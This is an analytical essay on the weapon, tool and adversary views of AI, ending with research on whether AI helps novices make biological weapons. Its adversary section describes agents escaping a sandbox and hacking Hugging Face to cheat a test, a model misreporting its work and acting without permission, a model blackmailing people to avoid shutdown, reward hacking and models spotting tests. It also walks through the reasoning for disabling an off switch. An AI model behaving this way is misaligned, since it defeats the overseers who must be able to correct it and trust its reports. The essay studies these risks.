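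They also doubt that AI will far outperform people at most important tasks. As a test of this view, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has narrowly held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

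They also argue that new technology spreads slowly. Companies first have to turn a new AI method into products, then people have to learn to use them, and finally organizations have to change how they work. When electricity reached factories, owners who only replaced their steam engines gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the last and slowest stage had barely begun, even in software engineering. His team had found that over about two years, AI agents became much more accurate but only five to ten percentage points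 more reliable.

Slow adoption makes some disasters less likely. An AI system cannot crash a power grid by mistake if the operator has not connected it to the controls, and the delay gives regulators time to set rules first. But slow adoption protects less against criminals and terrorists, who do not have to retrain a workforce or rearrange a factory before they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), saying that the danger of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They were replying to Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. He accepted their account of jobs but not of risks, partly because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers do not foresee.

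Their original essay also excludes military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. They think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, because a country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself and so has a reason to be careful. That may well be true of accidents, but their essay barely addresses whether AI could make a great-power war more destructive.

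### Defenses where the harm is done

Narayanan and Kapoor think society should stop misuse mainly at the point of attack, because a request to a model often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants an employee's password. Refusing all such requests would stop the model from helping the criminal, but would also make it useless to honest customers who need these emails. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraudulent message whoever wrote it. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and keep track of dangerous materials.

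They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was feasible because governments could control the materials for a bomb. AI needs advanced chips, but the methods for building it are widely known and adversaries can catch up within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and perhaps control what researchers publish. If one model leaked or training became much cheaper, nonproliferation would fail, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defenses.

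In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software, treating it as a munition for export purposes and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have also been free to download for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful. When computer worms first spread, attackers had the advantage for a time, and teenagers could take major websites offline. AI could bring back such a period, with schools, hospitals and power grids most exposed.

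This approach has a serious weakness in practice because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States has so far done little of the work. A government that neither restricts AI nor pays for defenses is following only the half of their advice that favors leaving companies alone.

### Likenesses to nuclear weapons

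Several critics of the nuclear comparison have listed ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn name three: AI has far more uses, it has no ingredient as easy to control as uranium, and its strategic value increases gradually. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful, just as a slightly better engine or machine gun is. They allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider the idea unproven.

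A table by Klyman and Piliero lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear technology. Both could cause catastrophes, have military and civilian uses, encourage arms races and carry a risk of miscalculation between rivals. Only AI is general-purpose, often openly available, mainly in private hands and rapidly getting cheaper. The table also lists as a difference that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, which describes its record as of 2024 more than the technology itself. Several of the other differences are reasons for concern, because a dangerous technology that is cheap, privately held and downloadable could be harder to control than a bomb. Klyman and Piliero make this point themselves, noting that once a developer has openly released a model, almost nothing can stop it from spreading, and users can remove its safeguards cheaply.

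People who hold this view conclude that governments should limit how a technology is used when they cannot limit who has it. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous naval encounters without giving up any ships. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not use cyberattacks to steal commercial secrets, though neither could remove the other's ability to do so. The naval agreement lasted, but within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the cyber promise. Hackers are harder to identify than the crew of a ship that makes a dangerous maneuver in front of witnesses, and misuse of AI will often be more like hacking in this respect.

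In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI's harm will resemble a nuclear winter more than a nuclear attack, because it will spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. They think disinformation, polarization and fake media already weaken democracy, and that people who wait for a single catastrophe may overlook this. RAND (2026) similarly warns that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life, and that AI's value would then depend on how much its benefits outweigh the damage.

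The comparison with nuclear winter concerns how harm spreads and does not imply that the harm would be small. In Xia and colleagues' scenarios, famine threatens far more people than the explosions kill. But nobody has shown that disinformation could cause harm on that scale, and other supporters of the tool view doubt even claims of smaller harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that the AI manipulation of elections many people expected has not happened. They take slower harms such as surveillance and inequality seriously, but doubt that these would threaten humanity's survival.

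### When a ban comes too late

A law against a harmful use can work by deterring people or by letting the police stop them in time. During the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on each other's armies, partly because each expected retaliation. The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or never to be identified. The authorities then have to find the attacker before the attack, and they will sometimes fail. The Japanese police did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from attacking the Tokyo subway, almost nine months after it had released sarin in Matsumoto.

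Countries can survive such failures when each attack does limited damage. Japan arrested the movement's leaders and passed new laws, and the group never carried out another deadly gas attack. If the first attack had released a virus able to cause a pandemic, the arrests would have come too late.

Stopping 99 percent of attempts would be an extraordinary record for the police, but if 100 people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would still be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A country can recover from a bombing, but even a 1 percent chance of an act that could kill millions would be alarming. To keep the chance that low, the police would have to stop about 99.99 percent of attempts.

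Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because the defenses they propose include more than punishment. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker before any harm occurs, and it works whether the attacker learned from an AI model or a textbook. They argue that terrorists' use of AI doesn't make biological attacks an AI risk, any more than their use of the internet makes such attacks an internet risk. This argument is convincing if AI adds little to what people could already find, and if anyone building a weapon has to go through a supplier who screens orders. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no special materials, and for any attack in which AI could help people get around the screening.

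If these defenses are not enough, supporters of the tool view would have to accept controls on some AI models before anyone misuses them. Developers might have to test a model for a few extremely dangerous abilities, restrict who can use them, and prevent the model from being downloaded, because a public release cannot be undone. The company that released the model would then share responsibility with the user. Supporters could accept this without agreeing that AI is a weapon, just as the rule protecting dikes does not treat dikes as weapons.

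### Whether the user is in control

Calling AI a tool assumes that it does what its user directs, or at least that its failures are ordinary malfunctions and not the result of goals of its own. This is a prediction about how future systems will behave, and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about superintelligence, disputes it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects six of their claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals.

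Narayanan and Kapoor think such control is not particularly hard. They argue that organizations do not hand important decisions to untested systems. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be sent back for repairs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This should catch systems that misunderstand instructions. It is less likely to catch a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power, because that system would pass every test before then. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this possibility and regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep outside safeguards in case both fail. Whether these measures are enough depends partly on how often AI systems have already escaped their users' control.

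The tool view is also harder to maintain if people want AI to refuse some orders. Patel expects AI to do nearly all military and government work within 20 years. He worries about armies that obey any command, so he wants AI systems to have a robust sense of morality. His examples are the East German border guards who did not shoot when the Berlin Wall opened in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. They prevented disasters because they used their own judgment instead of acting as tools. An AI soldier that could do the same would be safer in the hands of a tyrant, but its user would no longer fully control it, and its behavior would depend heavily on who had chosen its values.

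Narayanan and Kapoor limit how far ahead their view applies. In a footnote to their September 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little human help. In a 2026 lecture, Narayanan applies the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", though he doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would cause sudden changes outside it.

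If users do not control the most capable systems, supporters of the tool view would have to give up the claim that responsibility lies with users. A user who gave a harmless instruction could hardly be blamed for a disaster caused by the system's own goals, so more of the blame would fall on the developer. Safety measures would have to be built into the system as well as its surroundings. Patel's competing suppliers would no longer be very reassuring, because each additional company building such systems would add another chance for one to escape control. Bans on harmful uses would still restrain people, but an AI system pursuing its own goals would have no reason to obey the bans unless someone could enforce them against it.

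## The view that AI could become an adversary

People who hold the adversary view think that a sufficiently capable AI could act against people in pursuit of its own goals, whoever owned it. The weapon view and the tool view, by contrast, both assume that a person decides what AI does. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, an article for The Nation, Klare (2026) writes that superintelligence would be "a mathematical construct with its own aspirations and preferences", with no loyalty to its makers, and that it would not be a tool or resemble steam power or electricity.

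This view reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, agreed that this was possible. Six days after Coxon's announcement, President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an agreement with China to ban superintelligence.

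### Fifty million minds in one place

Amodei's comparison of chips with nuclear weapons supports the weapon view, but *The Adolescence of Technology* also contains a thought experiment about AI as an adversary. Amodei asks readers to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. These people think ten times as fast as everyone else, and the adviser has to decide what is worrying about them.

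Amodei compares advanced AI to a powerful new country of 50 million, which he thinks a competent adviser would probably call the most serious threat to national security in a century, and possibly ever. The past century includes Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both of which Amodei mentions as countries that people feared might take over the world, so the comparison is with a hostile great power rather than a bomb. An official who hears of a missing warhead asks who has it, but Amodei's adviser would ask whether the 50 million were hostile and whether they could dominate the world through better weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing.

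Hostile AI is one of five worries Amodei lists. Terrorists might use the geniuses to carry out attacks, or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could put most other people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilize the world in ways nobody has foreseen. Someone could therefore accept the adviser's verdict and still think the main danger would come from people rather than AI.

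The thought experiment also assumes advantages that AI might not have. A great power has territory, soldiers and its own power stations, while these geniuses would run on computers in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Amodei considers their lack of bodies the best objection to the idea that they could take over. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design their own robots, and that they could hire people, who already do much of their work for employers they have never met. The point about hiring is persuasive as long as the people don't know who they are working for. Once a government found out, it could cut off the electricity, unless the system had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

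### Goals that nobody chose

Amodei leaves open whether the geniuses would be hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue that superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous even if it felt no hostility. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument step by step.

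The view that AI could become an adversary begins with how companies make AI. Developers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's answers score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line as programmers do with ordinary software. They cannot yet interpret those numbers well enough to tell what the model is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown, and *Grown, Not Crafted*, on their book's website, gives this as a reason not to think of AI as "just another tool".

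Different aims could earn an AI the same score in training and lead to different behavior only later. Soares illustrated this on the Clearer Thinking podcast with human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, because such foods were hard to get. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat badly. Training might similarly give an AI an aim that makes it helpful today but not once it has far more options. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can examine the results of training and correct them.

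The second step is that an AI able to complete long, difficult tasks will behave as though it has goals. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it and keeps playing to win, though it has no feelings about chess. Companies want the same persistence from AI agents, because a project that lasts weeks will run into problems nobody planned for.

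MIRI argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to remove human interference and gather resources at people's expense, even if it feels no hatred or fear of death. If people give it a new goal, it will probably not achieve the old one, and if they switch it off, it will achieve nothing. Money, computers and influence help with nearly every goal.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a system might behave well at first. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of reaching its goal if nobody interferes, and a 20 percent chance that people will switch it off first. If it cooperates, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If it instead tries to disable the off switch, and people are certain to shut it down if it fails, it does better than 72 percent only if the attempt has more than an 80 percent chance of working. A system with this goal would therefore leave the switch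 alone until it was capable enough to pass that threshold.

The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence would be able to win such a conflict. MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and points out that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules, and the program could play millions of practice games against itself, while no one can practice taking over the world that way.

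Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about those systems are wrong. The theory he disputes depends on a model pursuing a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Amodei worries more about strange behavior that happens to be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that people deserve extinction because of how they treat animals. The dangerous AI he describes is more like a disturbed person than a perfect strategist, so there is more hope that developers could train it to have a better character.

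Reviewers of the book found gaps in the reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not fully explaining some of their premises. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument by a reviewer who agrees with about half of what they say, argues that they prove much less than they claim and rely on two premises they never make explicit. A review in Lawfare says the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

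### Whether it could kill everyone

Most of the proposed ways for AI to kill people on a vast scale involve disease, nuclear war, attacks on infrastructure or damage to the climate. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of all of these except attacks on infrastructure. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

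Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out such a scenario in detail. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A scenario had to end in complete extinction to count, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

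They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the weapons to hit them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

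The result for disease was less reassuring. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to find and kill the survivors after the rest of society had collapsed. The team could not rule out this route to extinction or determine whether it was likely, according to the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

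Altering the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thought people would survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving toward the poles. However, factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but it is still an enormous amount to make without anyone noticing, and the report says it is unclear how AI would help.

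The study names four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of being present, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. The true chance would probably be higher because having one can make another more likely. For example, an AI that was very good at persuading people could persuade some of them to give it control of machines. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but opposes halting AI development because people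 would lose too many benefits.

RAND concludes that extinction is plausible only if somebody or something deliberately seeks it. MIRI's argument requires an AI that treats killing everyone as a step toward some other goal, even if it doesn't want extinction for its own sake. An AI that wanted only to stop people from interfering might do so by taking control of governments and weapons, and leave most people alive.

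Extinction is also a much higher standard than a comparison with war requires. A nuclear war that left a few thousand survivors would not meet RAND's definition, although it would kill roughly a hundred times as many people as the Second World War. To match the Second World War's death toll, an AI would not need to aim for extinction, hunt down isolated communities, or survive without people to run the power stations. The study therefore gives little reassurance to someone who fears tens of millions of deaths.

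Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, was more skeptical in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Information Age as *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). Walsh ranks five scenarios from least to most probable, which is also roughly the order from vaguest to most precise. The least probable is that superintelligence would use some method people cannot imagine. Walsh compares this to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war, and finds the scenario annoying because nobody can argue against it. A defender could reply that a person who plays the chess engine Stockfish can be sure of losing without predicting its moves. That confidence comes from Stockfish's many past wins, though, and no AI has a similar record against humanity.

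In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI designed to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. Walsh, like Narayanan and Kapoor, replies that intelligence is not the same as power. A paperclip factory needs planning permission, and protesters and courts would get in the way, as they already do with data centers. But companies are still building data centers despite the protests, and such obstacles would do less to stop a system that hides its purpose or acts through a company with money and lawyers.

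Walsh ranks biological weapons third and thinks killing everyone with a virus would be remarkably hard, because viruses that spread easily are usually less deadly. Smallpox was one exception. It spread widely for centuries and killed about 30 percent of the people who caught its main form. A disease like that could kill far more people than any war has, though it would not end the species.

### What models have done so far

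Klare's main evidence that AI will pursue its own interests is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During tests of several models' hacking abilities, AI agents escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

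The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers but misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, so they kept breaking into systems even though this did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

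This supports part of MIRI's argument. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a high score, and an earlier stage of training had reinforced similar cheating. Some also began collecting passwords and access they did not need for their tasks, as MIRI would expect of systems with almost any goal. But Klare's phrase "aspirations and preferences" goes further than the evidence. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone.

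The circumstances were also unusual, because OpenAI had removed many of the protections that its customers' models have. It later found that restoring ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. Monitoring that the company already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity. AI companies benefit when their products seem powerful, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

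In September OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the next month. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

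Amodei reports more dramatic behavior in laboratory experiments. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and models from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was allowed during training.

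Critics object that such experiments trap the model by creating situations where bad behavior is the obvious response. Amodei replies that real training might contain similar traps that nobody notices until later, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. This is a fair answer to the charge that the results are meaningless, but it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, where people rarely tell it that they are about to shut it down.

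None of this comes close to meeting RAND's four conditions. No model is known to have adopted human extinction as an objective. The agents in July controlled servers, not weapons or factories, and they depended entirely on computers that people were running. The evidence is strongest for deception, but lying about an unfinished task is much easier than keeping a secret from thousands of people for years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The safety report predates the July incident, in which agents evaded oversight for weeks, but the rest of its assessment still seems right.

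### Whether there would be a warning

If dangerous AI systems misbehave while they are still weak, developers can study the failures and correct them. MIRI doubts this will work for superintelligence, because the first attempt to control it may be the only one. A model might also behave well only during tests. MIRI compares such tests to testing a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game.

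There is some evidence for this concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it would treat a test as real, it behaved worse. MIRI also warns that if developers reject models that show dangerous reasoning, they may end up with models that hide it.

Skeptics can point out that the warnings so far have been early and public, and that OpenAI responded to them. After the July incident it paused some of its training, and it gave up a commercial release because a model did badly on tests. Current models often describe their misconduct in their written reasoning, which let investigators reconstruct what the agents had done. Yann LeCun, the founder of the AI company AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, although he says anyone's estimate is a wild guess.

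Some people expect well-behaved AI systems to restrain the others, much as great powers restrain one another. Amodei gives two reasons to doubt this. AI companies use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's models may be present in all of them. And if attack is easier than defense, as it may be with biological weapons, a few hostile systems could do terrible damage even if most were on people's side.

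Models do not always become more obedient as they become more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it was also less honest about its work and less likely to ask permission.

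## Whether AI would let small groups cause a pandemic

Researchers and AI companies discuss a deliberate pandemic more than any other way someone might use AI to kill as many people as a world war. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a small group could do enormous damage without an army or an arsenal. The group would first have to make or obtain a suitable organism and release it. Since 2023, researchers have been running experiments to test whether AI makes this easier.

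### Ability and motive

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired in 2000. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large facilities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to let individuals cause destruction on that scale.

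Amodei quotes Joy at length and adds that someone with the skill to release a plague today is probably a disciplined person with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill huge numbers of strangers, and most people who do want to are too unskilled or disorganized to manage it. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between ability and restraint by giving a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist.

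There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, sent bombs through the mail for nearly 20 years, Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and Bruce Ivins was an expert on anthrax. None of them caused an outbreak that spread from person to person, and Amodei concludes that even they lacked the ability. He is probably right about Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo, but this is less obvious for Ivins, a professional microbiologist who may not have wanted to start a pandemic.

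Skeptics have objected since 2023 that AI models only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. Amodei replies that some crucial practical knowledge was never online in a usable form, and that by the end of 2023 models could already provide more than a search could for some steps. Skeptics then argued that help with separate steps is not enough to produce a weapon. Amodei answers that a model can act like technical support, helping an ordinary person for weeks and working out what went wrong each time. Researchers can test, at least in part, whether models can do this.

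### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what was already available. A model that gives a clear explanation of a dangerous subject provides no uplift if a library book explains it just as well.

The cheapest way to assess this risk is to give the model an exam. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. Exams were useful while models did badly on them, because a model that knew little biology could not help an attacker much. Now that models outscore experts, exams don't show how much a beginner could do with the answers. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements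 are from an estimate of real danger.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. This covers more of the process than an exam does, but the ratings are opinions, usually from a handful of people.

Randomized trials give the clearest comparison of what novices can do with and without AI. Researchers assign novices to the two groups at random, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. These trials are slow, and developers released four leading models while one trial was still running. Researchers also can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trials use harmless substitute tasks, and someone has to judge how closely these resemble making a weapon.

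### Results on paper

RAND published one of the first controlled comparisons in January 2024. Small teams each spent up to 80 hours planning a biological attack on paper, some with an AI model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. At about the same time, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students and found that GPT-4 raised their scores slightly, though the increase could have been due to chance. Both results come from models that are now several generations old.

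Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, which led the company to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The estimate probably draws on a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. A better plan should improve an attacker's chances, but a plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

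In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI answered just over 17 percent correctly, compared with about 5 percent for those with only the internet. On a test of practical virology, the scores were 28 percent and 5 percent. The novices with AI sometimes did better than experts, and the models' safeguards did not prevent this. But they still got most of the answers wrong, and in a long process one serious mistake can ruin every later step.

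### Results in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest trial so far in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over up to eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus, but with harmless materials. About half the participants had only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

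Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

Other measures were more favorable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of it completed the core task that most people managed, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the low end would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

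The main result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because so few participants in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to do so. As a result, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It therefore cannot rule out the lower end of Anthropic's estimate, but it does count against the idea that AI in mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

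The outcome surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. One of the trial's authors writes in METR's account that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

A real attacker would face some difficulties that the volunteers did not. Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, while an attacker would have to acquire both without attracting attention. The volunteers also never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. In other ways the trial was harder than real life. The volunteers worked four hours a day and had to promise not to study at home, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker could practice for a year and would probably learn to use the models better.

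### Whether hands-on skill is the obstacle

Many biologists think the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that even well-funded programs were slow, expensive and often disappointing. If governments with teams of specialists struggled, a beginner with a chatbot should struggle more. Active Site's volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work, which seemed to confirm the importance of tacit knowledge.

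*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates that reading. It reports a later analysis of the volunteers' notebooks by RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. The analysis covered one task in which volunteers had to choose an approach on a computer before starting the physical work. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could work. The others had often chosen wrongly because the AI gave them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

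Many of the failures happened before manual skill mattered. The 41 percent may overstate what beginners can do, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift. That prediction is based on the advice newer models give, which nobody followed in a laboratory.

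In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, and about 131,500 people earned biology degrees in the United States in 2022. Learning to work out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed takes years. Jia and colleagues think an attacker could get by with mostly basic skills, and that society therefore should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

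They are persuasive about the basic skills, but the trial suggests that combining them is harder than learning each one separately. Although the volunteers could try each task as often as they liked, only about 6 percent completed all three core tasks. Jia and colleagues agree that troubleshooting is the hard part, but AI models are unusually good at it on exams. If newer models can troubleshoot as well for a beginner in a real laboratory, the need for tacit knowledge will protect people less than it did in 2025.

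### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each major model. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

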